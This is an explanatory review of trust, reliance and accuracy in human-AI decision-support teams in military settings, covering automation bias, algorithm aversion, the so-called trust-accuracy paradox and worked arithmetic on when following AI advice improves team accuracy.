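# Trust and accuracy in human-AI teams for military decision support

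## Military decision support and the meaning of trust, reliance and accuracy

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to advise the people who make military decisions. Software might label a vehicle in drone video "rocket launcher" for an analyst, or give a commander several plans for crossing a river. Such software is called a decision-support system because it provides information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. Psychologists and engineers who study people working with these systems ask how far they trust the advice and how often the resulting decisions are right. Testing whether personnel who trust a good system more also decide better requires a consistent definition of trust, but some studies use the word for a feeling and others for an action, such as a keystroke. This section therefore defines the terms first.

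### What the systems do, and who decides

*Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) traces decision support back to the 1970s, when systems mostly collated and displayed information for jobs like assigning military housing or planning officer numbers. In the 2000s, designers moved towards systems that recommended a decision. Newer systems use machine learning to process much more complex information, and some can also act on their own recommendations.

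Military decision-support software takes several forms. Identification software classifies what a camera or radar has picked up. Target-nomination software, of which the American Maven system is the best-known fielded example, proposes objects to strike. Triage software ranks casualties by how urgently they need treatment. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists faster data processing, automated mission planning and faster predictive targeting among the benefits the military hopes to get from investing in AI. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe future software that would rapidly generate many "courses of action", the army's term for candidate plans.

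"Accurate" has a plain meaning for identification but an unclear one for courses of action. The vehicle in the picture either is a rocket launcher or is not, and someone could in principle check. A plan cannot be checked this way against a correct answer, because the commander carries out only one of the candidates and nobody learns how the others would have gone.

The final decision belongs to a person, at least formally. *Trusted Partners*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), notes that people have kept supervisory control over the US military's automated systems, including the authorisation of lethal force. Madison and colleagues expect a similar split in future command posts, where software might prepare orders and plans with little oversight while commanders and their staff keep the critical decisions and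 the assessments that need judgement.

Having a human make the decision does not guarantee that the human adds anything to the AI's advice. Madison and colleagues draw on the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Under this idea, a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise acceptable control. They worry that AI in command and control could reduce people to supervising outputs they do not understand well enough to correct.

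### Tool or teammate

Konaev and colleagues describe an American ambition to use intelligent machines as "trusted partners" to their operators and not only as tools. However, they judged that the systems of 2021 were still largely tools. Much of the research literature has adopted the same vocabulary and uses the term "human-AI teams".

The National Academies report defends using the word "team" for groups that include AI systems. It defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and work towards a particular goal, and an AI system can be a member of such a group. According to the report, a teammate need not be human or human-like, since people and animals make good teams. The report adds that calling software a teammate does not give it any authority, because belonging to a team does not determine who controls whom.

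The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks calling AI a teammate is harmful. According to the review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he argues that the term suggests shared goals and distributed agency, blurs responsibility, and encourages designers to imitate human sociability. He wants them to build "supertools" instead, which keep the user in control and make it clear who is responsible for the result. His point about responsibility is especially important in military use, because software cannot be held accountable for a strike, so a person must be.

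Cohen and colleagues think many such objections confuse whether a person perceives the software as a teammate with whether the person and software, working interdependently, produce results that nobody could split into a human part and a machine part. They could produce such results even if the person regards the software as a mere object.

Much of the research on human-AI teams is about decision support. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers by who depends on whom, who leads and how members communicate, and found five main types of team. In 18 of the 54 studies in those papers, the human's role was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) summarises their result as showing that nearly half of the literature examines an "assistant" arrangement, in which one person and one AI work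 in sequence and the person always initiates the action.

Hughes and Habli also doubt that findings transfer freely between the types, and this seems right. The results of an experiment in which a person and an AI play a football video game side by side may have little bearing on an analyst reading labels off a screen. For questions about accuracy, it is enough to define a "human-AI team" as one or more people and an AI system working on the same task and judged by their joint result.

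### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and accuracy

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most common definition of trust in this field, which is the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are essential, because a person who can verify an answer without effort, or who loses nothing if it is wrong, does not need to trust the agent.

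Trust is an attitude, which researchers cannot observe directly, so they measure it mainly by asking people. Reliance is what a person does, whether that is following the system's advice, ignoring it or handing the task over altogether. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system ("it was right all last week") shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Factors such as workload, the effort of using the system and the person's confidence in their own ability also affect reliance, which is why Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

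An analyst may trust a vehicle classifier without relying on it. For example, the analyst may think the classifier is excellent but decide by eye because a column of trucks will be out of view in ten seconds and the software needs thirty. The analyst may also rely on a classifier without trusting it. If four hundred images are waiting and the shift ends in an hour, the analyst may accept the labels without looking, despite thinking the classifier is poor. An observer who inferred trust from the analyst's behaviour would be wrong in both cases.

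Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, but a much-cited 1995 definition by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treats it as an intention, the *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) combine these views in *Trust Us*. In their account, a person weighs how trustworthy the AI seems against the perceived risk, meaning what they expect to gain or lose without the AI's help, and then decides whether to trust it. Their example is a driver who says that the navigation system finds the best route at rush hour but stays on the usual road.

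The National Academies committee observes that many studies concerned with performance define or measure trust as reliance or compliance. This makes trust easy to measure, because researchers can simply count clicks, but such studies cannot test whether trust leads to reliance.

An AI system's trustworthiness is how much it deserves to be trusted. For a single recommendation, this is the probability that the recommendation is right. Wisniewski and colleagues separate actual from perceived trustworthiness because users generally do not know the actual level and must judge it from impressions, past experience and what others tell them. Researchers call a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the AI can do.

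Accuracy needs dividing up as well, because three different quantities go by the name:

- the AI's accuracy is the share of its recommendations that are correct
- the person's accuracy alone is the share of decisions the same person would get right without the AI
- team accuracy is the share of final decisions, made by a person who has seen the AI's advice, that are correct

A developer can measure the AI's accuracy on a test set without any soldiers taking part. Outcomes in the field, however, depend on the team's accuracy, which depends on what people do with the AI's advice.

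### Misuse, disuse and two biases

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. A third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a function without due regard for its effects on human performance. Such design and management decisions can lead operators to misuse or disuse the automation.

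False alarms commonly lead to disuse. Suppose that ten rocket launchers pass a sensor among 1,000 other vehicles. A detector flags nine of the launchers and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the other vehicles, which is 50. It has classified 959 of the 1,010 vehicles correctly, or about 95 per cent, but only nine of its 59 alerts, or about 15 per cent, are real. A single recommendation can therefore be much less trustworthy than the system's overall accuracy suggests. An operator who has chased a few dozen of these alerts will start to ignore them, and will then miss real launchers. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to the base rate, meaning how common the target is, which people often overlook when they set the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

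Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that this bias produces. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In an error of commission, people follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. An analyst makes an error of omission by overlooking an ambulance parked beside a target because the classifier drew no box around it. Nominating a water tanker as a target because the classifier labeled it a launcher, even though the video plainly shows a tanker, is an error of commission.

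The opposite tendency is called algorithm aversion, a term from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In forecasting, people often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that forecasts better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. For example, drivers become reluctant to use satellite navigation after it sends them on a bad detour, but think little of the same mistake when it is their own. The term has since come to cover rejecting algorithmic advice that a person should have followed. It overlaps with disuse, a broader term that also covers people who never switch the system on.

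### Four outcomes

An AI's recommendation is either right or wrong, and the person either follows or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. In the following invented example, an analyst labels 100 vehicles as military or civilian after seeing the AI's label for each. The AI labels 80 correctly. Working alone, the analyst would have labeled 70 correctly.

| | Analyst follows the advice | Analyst rejects the advice | Total |
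|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 70 (decision correct) | 10 (decision wrong) | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 12 (decision wrong) | 8 (decision correct) | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The team is correct when the analyst follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, so team accuracy is 70 + 8 = 78 per cent. The analyst gets eight more vehicles right with the AI than without it. But the AI alone would have scored 80 per cent, because the analyst corrected eight of its errors and overruled ten of its correct labels.

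Errors of commission are among the 12 cases where the analyst followed wrong advice, and cases of algorithm aversion are among the 10 where the analyst rejected right advice. Neither number alone measures a bias. The analyst might have made some of the 12 mistakes without any AI. In others, the image may have been too poor to read, so it was reasonable to follow a system that is right four times in five, even though its advice was wrong in those cases. The table includes errors of omission only if the AI's silence counts as advice that nothing is there.

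Two simplifications make the arithmetic easier. First, there are only two labels, so rejecting the wrong one automatically gives the right one. An analyst choosing among twenty vehicle types could correctly reject "tank" and still choose the wrong alternative. Second, the table counts all mistakes equally, although mistaking a civilian bus for a troop carrier may be far worse than the reverse.

The analyst followed the advice 82 times, but the team's score also depends on which recommendations those were. If the analyst had followed all 80 right recommendations and two wrong ones, the team would have scored 98. If the analyst had followed all 20 wrong recommendations and 62 right ones, the team would have scored 62. The table doesn't record how much the analyst trusted the advice, so someone would have to ask the analyst.

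## What the trust-accuracy paradox claims

The trust-accuracy paradox is the claim that people can come to trust an AI system more while the accuracy of their decisions stays the same or rises much less. Training, experience or a better display, for example, can raise trust without a matching gain in accuracy. This seems paradoxical because one would expect people who trust a good system to follow its good advice, and so to make more accurate decisions.

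Armed forces have practical reasons to care whether this claim is true. Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?*, an article for the news site Defense One, that the US Air Force's future plans depend on airmen trusting AI, and that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. If the claim holds, an air force could make its leaders and operators comfortable with AI and still misidentify as many vehicles as before.

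### Three versions of the claim

The claim can mean three different things, which need different evidence:

- People who trust the AI more do not decide better than people who trust it less. To test this, researchers give many people the same AI, ask how much they trust it, and compare the answers with each person's accuracy.
- A change that raises trust leaves accuracy where it was. This calls for an experiment in which chance decides who gets the change, and researchers measure both trust and accuracy.
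- A more accurate AI leads people to miss a larger share of its remaining errors. Here researchers vary the AI's accuracy and count how many of its wrong recommendations people catch. They do not need to measure trust at all.

Evidence for one version of the paradox can be misleading about another. Suppose the analysts who trust a vehicle classifier most are also the least experienced. They might be no more accurate than sceptical veterans, even though the classifier helps them a great deal. Comparing analysts would then seem to support the paradox, although raising any one analyst's trust might improve that analyst's accuracy.

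### A label with no settled source

No single paper appears to have introduced the phrase "trust-accuracy paradox" or fixed its meaning, and researchers have given similar names to different findings. The closest of these names is the "trust-performance paradox", which comes from experiments on outcome feedback.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps and colleagues used the name "trust paradox" in 2023 for a different idea, people's willingness to support AI technologies that they do not trust. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,008 US citizens in October 2022 about AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation, according to *The "trust paradox" of AI* (Dolan, 2023), a report on the news site PsyPost. They used conjoint analysis, which varies the features of a described technology to work out how much each one affects people's preferences.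 Support for using AI often exceeded trust in it, particularly for police surveillance. Belief that the technology works and a fear of missing out both seemed to contribute.

The finding by Kreps and colleagues suggests that people may adopt a system they distrust. It cannot show whether trust makes decisions more accurate, because the study compared two attitudes and its respondents made no decisions that could be right or wrong.

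### Feedback that raised reliance more than accuracy

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a change that raises trust also raises accuracy, and reported a trust-performance paradox. In two online experiments, 800 and 711 participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would go on a second date. The paper appeared at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, after a 2021 preprint.

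Participants saw each couple's ages, races and ratings of each other, and gave a probability from 0 to 100 per cent. They first made predictions alone for twelve couples, two of them for practice. They then saw the same couples again with an AI's prediction beside each one, and could revise their answers. The AI classified about 79 per cent of new cases correctly, and its predictions were on average more accurate than the participants' own. Some participants, chosen at random, also received outcome feedback: after each revised prediction, they learned what the couple had done. Others saw explanations of the AI's predictions, which had no robust effect on trust or accuracy.

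To measure trust, Ahn and colleagues used the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's prediction as a fraction of the distance available:

weight of advice = (final prediction − initial prediction) / (AI's prediction − initial prediction)

Suppose someone starts at 40 per cent and the AI predicts 60. Staying at 40 gives a weight of 0, moving to 50 gives 0.5, and adopting the AI's 60 gives 1. Going past the AI to 80 gives 2, which Ahn and colleagues call overshooting. Moving away from it to 30 gives −0.5, which they call contradicting. They left out cases where the person's first prediction was less than 15 points from the AI's, because the slider moved in steps of five points and small revisions were difficult.

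Ahn and colleagues call this measure "behavioural trust". In Lee and See's terms, however, it measures reliance.

Outcome feedback had the following effects, measured in standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the scores vary). The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and the central figures are their midpoints.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in weight of advice | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
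| Reduction in prediction error | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.27) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.17) |

Feedback clearly raised reliance in both experiments, but it clearly improved accuracy only in the first. In the second, the interval for the change in accuracy still includes the improvement found in the first, so accuracy may have improved there too. The results therefore support the claim that accuracy rose less than reliance, but not the stronger claim that accuracy did not rise.

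Even the weaker claim is hard to interpret. Reliance and error are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect a change of one standard deviation in reliance to produce a change of one standard deviation in error. For example, someone who switches entirely to an AI that is slightly more accurate than they are will change their reliance a lot but their accuracy only a little.

In exploratory analyses of why accuracy had not risen more, Ahn and colleagues found that feedback had made people's reactions more extreme. Overshooting rose from 8.5 to 21.3 per cent of cases, and contradicting from 3.2 to 6.6 per cent. The feedback group made more predictions with very small errors, but also more with very large ones. Participants who followed the AI and then learned that their own first prediction had been better relied on it less when judging the next couple, and their error on that couple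 tended to be larger. This resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described.

Overshooting did not always hurt, though. The average benefit of the advice kept rising until the weight reached about 2, where people moved their predictions twice the distance to the AI's, and fell only beyond that. The scoring may partly explain this. Error was the distance between the prediction and the outcome, which counted as 100 if the couple went on a second date and 0 if they did not. If a second date is 70 per cent likely, answering 70 gives an average error of 42 points, while answering 100 gives 30. Some of the overshooting may therefore have been a sensible response to an AI that was usually on the right side of 50.

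An earlier experiment produced a more direct example of trust rising without accuracy. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), researchers showed people the AI's confidence, an estimate of how likely each prediction was to be right. People who saw these figures trusted the AI more overall, and their trust followed its confidence more closely, but their decisions with the AI were not significantly more or less accurate than those of people who had not seen the figures. The researchers call this "puzzling" and suggest that people may have known too little that the AI did not already know. An analyst can see from a low confidence figure that a label may be wrong, but this helps only if the analyst can work out a better one.

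### Trusting people and wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments that provide evidence on whether people who trust AI more make better decisions. The experiments used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

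Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification, so it was wrong about half the time.

The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

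Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 for people working alone. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to get more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave used a three-question scale to measure trust separately from reliance. In the first experiment, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. Across all 1,372 participants, more trusting people had a wider gap between their accuracy when the AI was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

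This supports the claim that people who trust an AI do not decide better, but only for cases where the AI is often wrong. Even with a chatbot that was right about half the time, participants with access solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people working alone, because the puzzles were hard. The same readiness to follow the chatbot's advice would probably have helped them more if it had been more reliable.

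The link with trust is also only a correlation. Participants filled in the trust scale after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. But trust was not simply a sign of weaker reasoning ability, because it correlated only weakly with the other personal traits that Shaw and Nave measured.

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle, which is closer to the conditions of much military work. Without the chatbot, those under time pressure solved 32.6 per cent of the puzzles, against 46.9 per cent for people with unlimited time. Time-pressured participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3 per cent when it was right, more than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. When it was wrong, they solved only 12.1 per cent, fewer than time-pressured participants without the chatbot.

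In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the comparison group rejected 20.0 per cent. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 per cent against 87.6. They were therefore better at discrimination, which means following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

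Feedback had worked less well in the speed-dating experiments, perhaps because a person can check the price of a ball by stopping to think, but not whether two strangers went on another date. Shaw and Nave also combined feedback with payment, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports a similar rise in confidence on a different task, found by Valerio Capraro, a psychologist at the University of Milan-Bicocca, and colleagues. They asked people about small visual details in films, choosing questions that their AI almost always got wrong. People working alone answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while those with access to the AI answered 9.2 per cent correctly. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent.

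The researchers selected questions that the AI fails, so their figures do not show how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. The drop in declined answers still matters for identification work, where "unknown" is often the right label for a blurred vehicle. An analyst who stops using that label because the software always offers a name may make errors they would not have made unaided.

### Better AI and missed errors

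The claim that a more accurate AI leads people to miss more of its remaining errors comes mostly from research on automation bias. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed studies from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while using automation they could have checked. Of the 890 papers identified, 40 met the review's criteria, and only six of those were about health care.

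Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks, although many researchers had believed it occurs only when people juggle several, such as flying an aircraft while monitoring its instruments. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis, and checking the automation's answer was complicated. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias is associated with the mental load of the decision. They also warned that studies reported the bias in very different ways and that few gave its statistical significance relative to a control condition.

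Their main conclusion is therefore about how hard the advice is to check, not how often it is right. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a separate 2017 study by Lyell and colleagues, cites earlier research in stating that highly accurate automation increases the rate of automation bias, so that clinicians are less able to detect a failure when one occurs. It adds that attempts to counter the bias, including training about it and prompts to check the advice, had achieved little.

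One explanation is that checking takes effort and finds little when errors are rare. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research on a "human-AI contracting paradox". As AI becomes more reliable, an organisation must pay more to keep people checking output that is almost always correct. Rational leaders may then limit the AI's use, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

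An analyst can miss a larger share of a classifier's errors but fewer errors in total. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 vehicles in 100 and an analyst catches eight of the mistakes, so 12 get through. A better classifier mislabels five, and the analyst, now less watchful, catches one. The analyst now misses 80 per cent of the errors instead of 60 per cent, but four get through instead of 12. The team is worse off only if the remaining mistakes are much more serious, or if the analyst overrules more of the correct labels.

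*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of another way a better AI can reduce team accuracy. In the model, a person has some evidence of their own and also receives an AI's recommendation. If both rest partly on the same evidence, their agreement means less than it seems to. For instance, an analyst and a classifier may both mistake the same shadow for a launch tube. An analyst who treats the classifier's output as independent evidence counts the shadow twice. In the model, people who ignore such overlap can become less accurate when the AI becomes more capable. Some distrust can then improve their decisions by offsetting the double counting.

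### Evidence that trust and performance rise together

Other researchers report that higher trust accompanies better performance. The review *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists a positive correlation between trust and team performance as a well-established finding in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Another review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, describes a study in which signs of an AI agent's ability and goodwill predicted whether people complied with its requests and how well they performed.

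Decision support also tends to help overall. In *Automation bias*, a review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted that most research finds clinicians perform better with such systems, although people often fail to recognise the new errors the systems can introduce.

These findings are compatible with the trust-accuracy paradox, because trust and performance can be correlated without trust improving anyone's decisions. Users get good results from a reliable AI and also come to trust it. Trust and performance will therefore rise together across teams with bad and good AI systems, even if trusting any one of those systems more wouldn't improve performance. Teams may also trust an AI because they have already done well with it. To find out whether trust itself helps, researchers have to keep the AI the same and change only the trust.

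More trust may still help people who underuse a good AI's advice. Ozdaglar applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with the help of chatbots. AI assistance raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, although they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Calibrating their trust would have added only about 2.6 more points with GPT-4o, and almost nothing with Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model.

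### A paradox or a mistaken expectation

The word "paradox" suggests that trust and accuracy should increase together but do not. Ahn and colleagues did expect them to increase together. Before collecting their data, they registered the prediction that feedback and explanations would make people more accurate by increasing their trust in the AI. This was reasonable because the AI was more accurate on average than the participants.

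But the expectation depends on two further steps. Greater trust has to increase reliance, which it does not always do, and the added reliance has to occur in cases where the AI is right and the person would otherwise have been wrong. The analyst in the earlier example rejected ten correct labels and eight wrong ones. If greater trust led that analyst to rely on the AI completely and accept all 18, ten more decisions would be right and eight more would be wrong, so accuracy would rise only from 78 to 80 per cent.

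"Mistaken expectation" therefore describes most of these results better than "paradox". The experiments show that a rise in trust is poor evidence of a rise in accuracy, not that trust is useless or generally makes decisions worse. To find out whether its analysts are identifying vehicles more accurately, a force has to count their correct identifications.

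## Calibrated trust, and when more trust makes decisions better

More trust in a classifier can make an analyst's decisions more or less accurate, depending on how accurate the analyst and the classifier are and which recommendations the analyst starts to follow. A short calculation shows how much each factor matters.

### When following the AI more often helps

Suppose an analyst labels vehicles as military or civilian. For each vehicle, the analyst forms an opinion, sees the AI's label and then decides. The analyst's first opinion is right with probability *h*, and the AI's label is right with probability *a*. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the analyst's first opinion is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the AI's label is wrong.

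The analyst keeps their answer when the AI agrees with it, and switches to the AI's label in a share *s* of the cases where they disagree. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance in the same way, because when the person and the AI agree, we cannot tell whose opinion the person relied on. A more trusting analyst will usually have a higher switch rate *s*.

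The final decision is right in three situations:

- both are right, which has probability ha
- only the analyst is right, and does not switch, which has probability h(1 − a)(1 − s)
- only the AI is right, and the analyst switches, which has probability (1 − h)as

Adding these gives the team's accuracy:

team accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − s) + (1 − h)as

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves a simpler form:

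team accuracy = h + s(a − h)

More switching therefore helps if the AI is more accurate than the analyst, hurts if it is less accurate, and changes nothing if they are equally accurate. The table shows the results for an analyst who is right 70 per cent of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Analyst never switches | Analyst switches in 60% of disagreements | Analyst always switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 82% | 90% |
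| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 58% | 50% |

With only two labels, an AI that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. The AI in the simulated drone missions run by Colin Holbrook and colleagues was like this, because its advice was random. Raising the switch rate from 60 to 80 per cent would raise accuracy from 82 to 86 per cent with the best of these AIs and lower it from 58 to 54 per cent with the worst. Training that made analysts more trusting could therefore raise or lower their accuracy.

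The formula also implies that if the analyst switches at the same rate whether the AI is right or wrong, team accuracy falls between *h* and *a*. The team therefore cannot achieve complementarity, which means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

The formula assumes that *h* is fixed, but people may think less carefully when they know an AI's answer is coming. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real systems show the recommendation at the start, so the person never forms a separate first opinion.

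### Telling right advice from wrong

An analyst may switch more readily when the AI is right than when it is wrong, for instance because a second look at the image confirms the AI's label. Let *r* be the switch rate when the AI is right and *w* the switch rate when it is wrong. The formula becomes:

team accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − w) + (1 − h)ar

The gap between *r* and *w* measures the analyst's discrimination. If discrimination is perfect, *r* is 1 and *w* is 0, and the team errs only when both the analyst and the AI are wrong. For the analyst who is right 70 per cent of the time, team accuracy would then be 97 per cent with the 90 per cent AI, 91 per cent with the 70 per cent AI, and 85 per cent with the 50 per cent AI.

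The last figure shows how unrealistic perfect discrimination is. Someone who could always tell whether a coin toss had given the right label would already know the label. In practice, people have to tell the classifier's right labels from its wrong ones using partial knowledge, such as knowing that it often fails at night, or by noticing something in the image on a second look.

A more accurate AI is also harder to improve on. If an analyst is right about 70 of 100 vehicles and an AI is right about 90, then on average only the AI is right about 27 and only the analyst is right about seven. To beat the AI, the analyst must correct more errors among those seven than they introduce among the 27, which means overruling wrong advice at nearly four times the rate of right advice. If the AI were right about only 70 vehicles, each group would contain 21, and the analyst would only need to overrule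 wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice.

Experiments broadly fit this arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

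The results depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When the AI was better, people using it beat people alone by 0.74 standard deviations but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, as the formula predicts for people who discriminate little between good and bad advice. When people were better, those using the AI beat those working alone by 0.46. Switching to a weaker adviser's answers at a constant rate, whether or not they are right, would have lowered accuracy, so people in those experiments must have been discriminating.

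Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks that show the difference. Both used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Range possible with a constant switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 55–73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 73–81% |

People would get the hotel result by switching to the AI's answer in about 78 per cent of disagreements, regardless of who was right. The bird result is well above what any constant switch rate could give. It is not far below the 95 per cent that people would reach if they always chose the right answer when either they or the AI had it, assuming independent errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. Some participants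 also saw how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them, which may have helped.

The same overall pattern appears with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Those 171 results are less than a tenth of the total and may not be typical.

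Neither analysis shows that a force should replace its analysts with software. Where law or policy requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and a person alone, and the person with AI usually did better. The team's shortfall against the AI alone shows how much accuracy was lost by involving a person in the tasks studied, most of which took place in laboratories.

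Part of this loss may come from switching too often or too rarely, and part from switching in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate the two by comparing the participants' actual score with two benchmarks. The first is the best score a perfectly rational person could get by choosing between the human's answer and the AI's. The second is the best score that person could get if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The difference between the two benchmarks is the reliance loss, and the difference between the second benchmark and the participants' actual score is the discrimination loss.

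Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their accuracy very little. Almost all of the accuracy they lost came from following it on the wrong questions. This is because, in the formula, the switch rate hardly affects accuracy when *a* and *h* are nearly equal, so only better discrimination can raise accuracy much.

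Relying more on an AI can still make people's decisions more accurate, even if they get no better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right in 75 per cent of cases. With one presentation, participants followed right advice more often than with another (77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8), but they overruled wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent, compared with 43.8). They were more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its errors. Even so, the share of cases in which they either followed right advice or overruled wrong advice was higher, at about 67 per cent compared with 62. Following every recommendation would have raised that share to 75 per cent.

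### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the AI can do, either on average or case by case. An analyst's trust in a classifier is calibrated on average if their overall confidence in it matches its overall accuracy. It is calibrated case by case if their confidence in each label matches the chance that that label is right.

Lee and See use the terms calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust matches capability. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An analyst with poor resolution trusts a classifier that is right 60 per cent of the time almost as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time.

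Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, an analyst might trust the software to detect vehicles but not to identify their type. With high temporal specificity, the analyst's trust changes from moment to moment with the system's capability, for example when fog reduces it.

The rocket-launcher detector described earlier shows why functional specificity matters. It classified about 95 per cent of vehicles correctly, but only nine of its 59 alerts were correct, compared with 950 of the 951 vehicles it did not flag. An operator who gave every output 95 per cent trust would be calibrated on average but would trust the alerts far too much, because the *a* in the formula is only 15 per cent for an alert.

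A person's trust in an AI can match its average accuracy without helping them judge when to follow it. Schoeffer and colleagues use the example of an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who follows it equally often. If the person picks those seven cases at random, they will be right only 58 per cent of the time, even though their trust appears well calibrated. They get 49 per cent from following right advice and 9 per cent from rejecting wrong advice. If they always followed the AI, they would be right 70 per cent of the time.

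The team's accuracy depends heavily on which seven recommendations the person follows. If they follow all the right ones and reject all the wrong ones, they score 100 per cent, but if they follow all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, they score 40 per cent. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same calculation for an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time, and the team's accuracy can range from 33 to 100 per cent.

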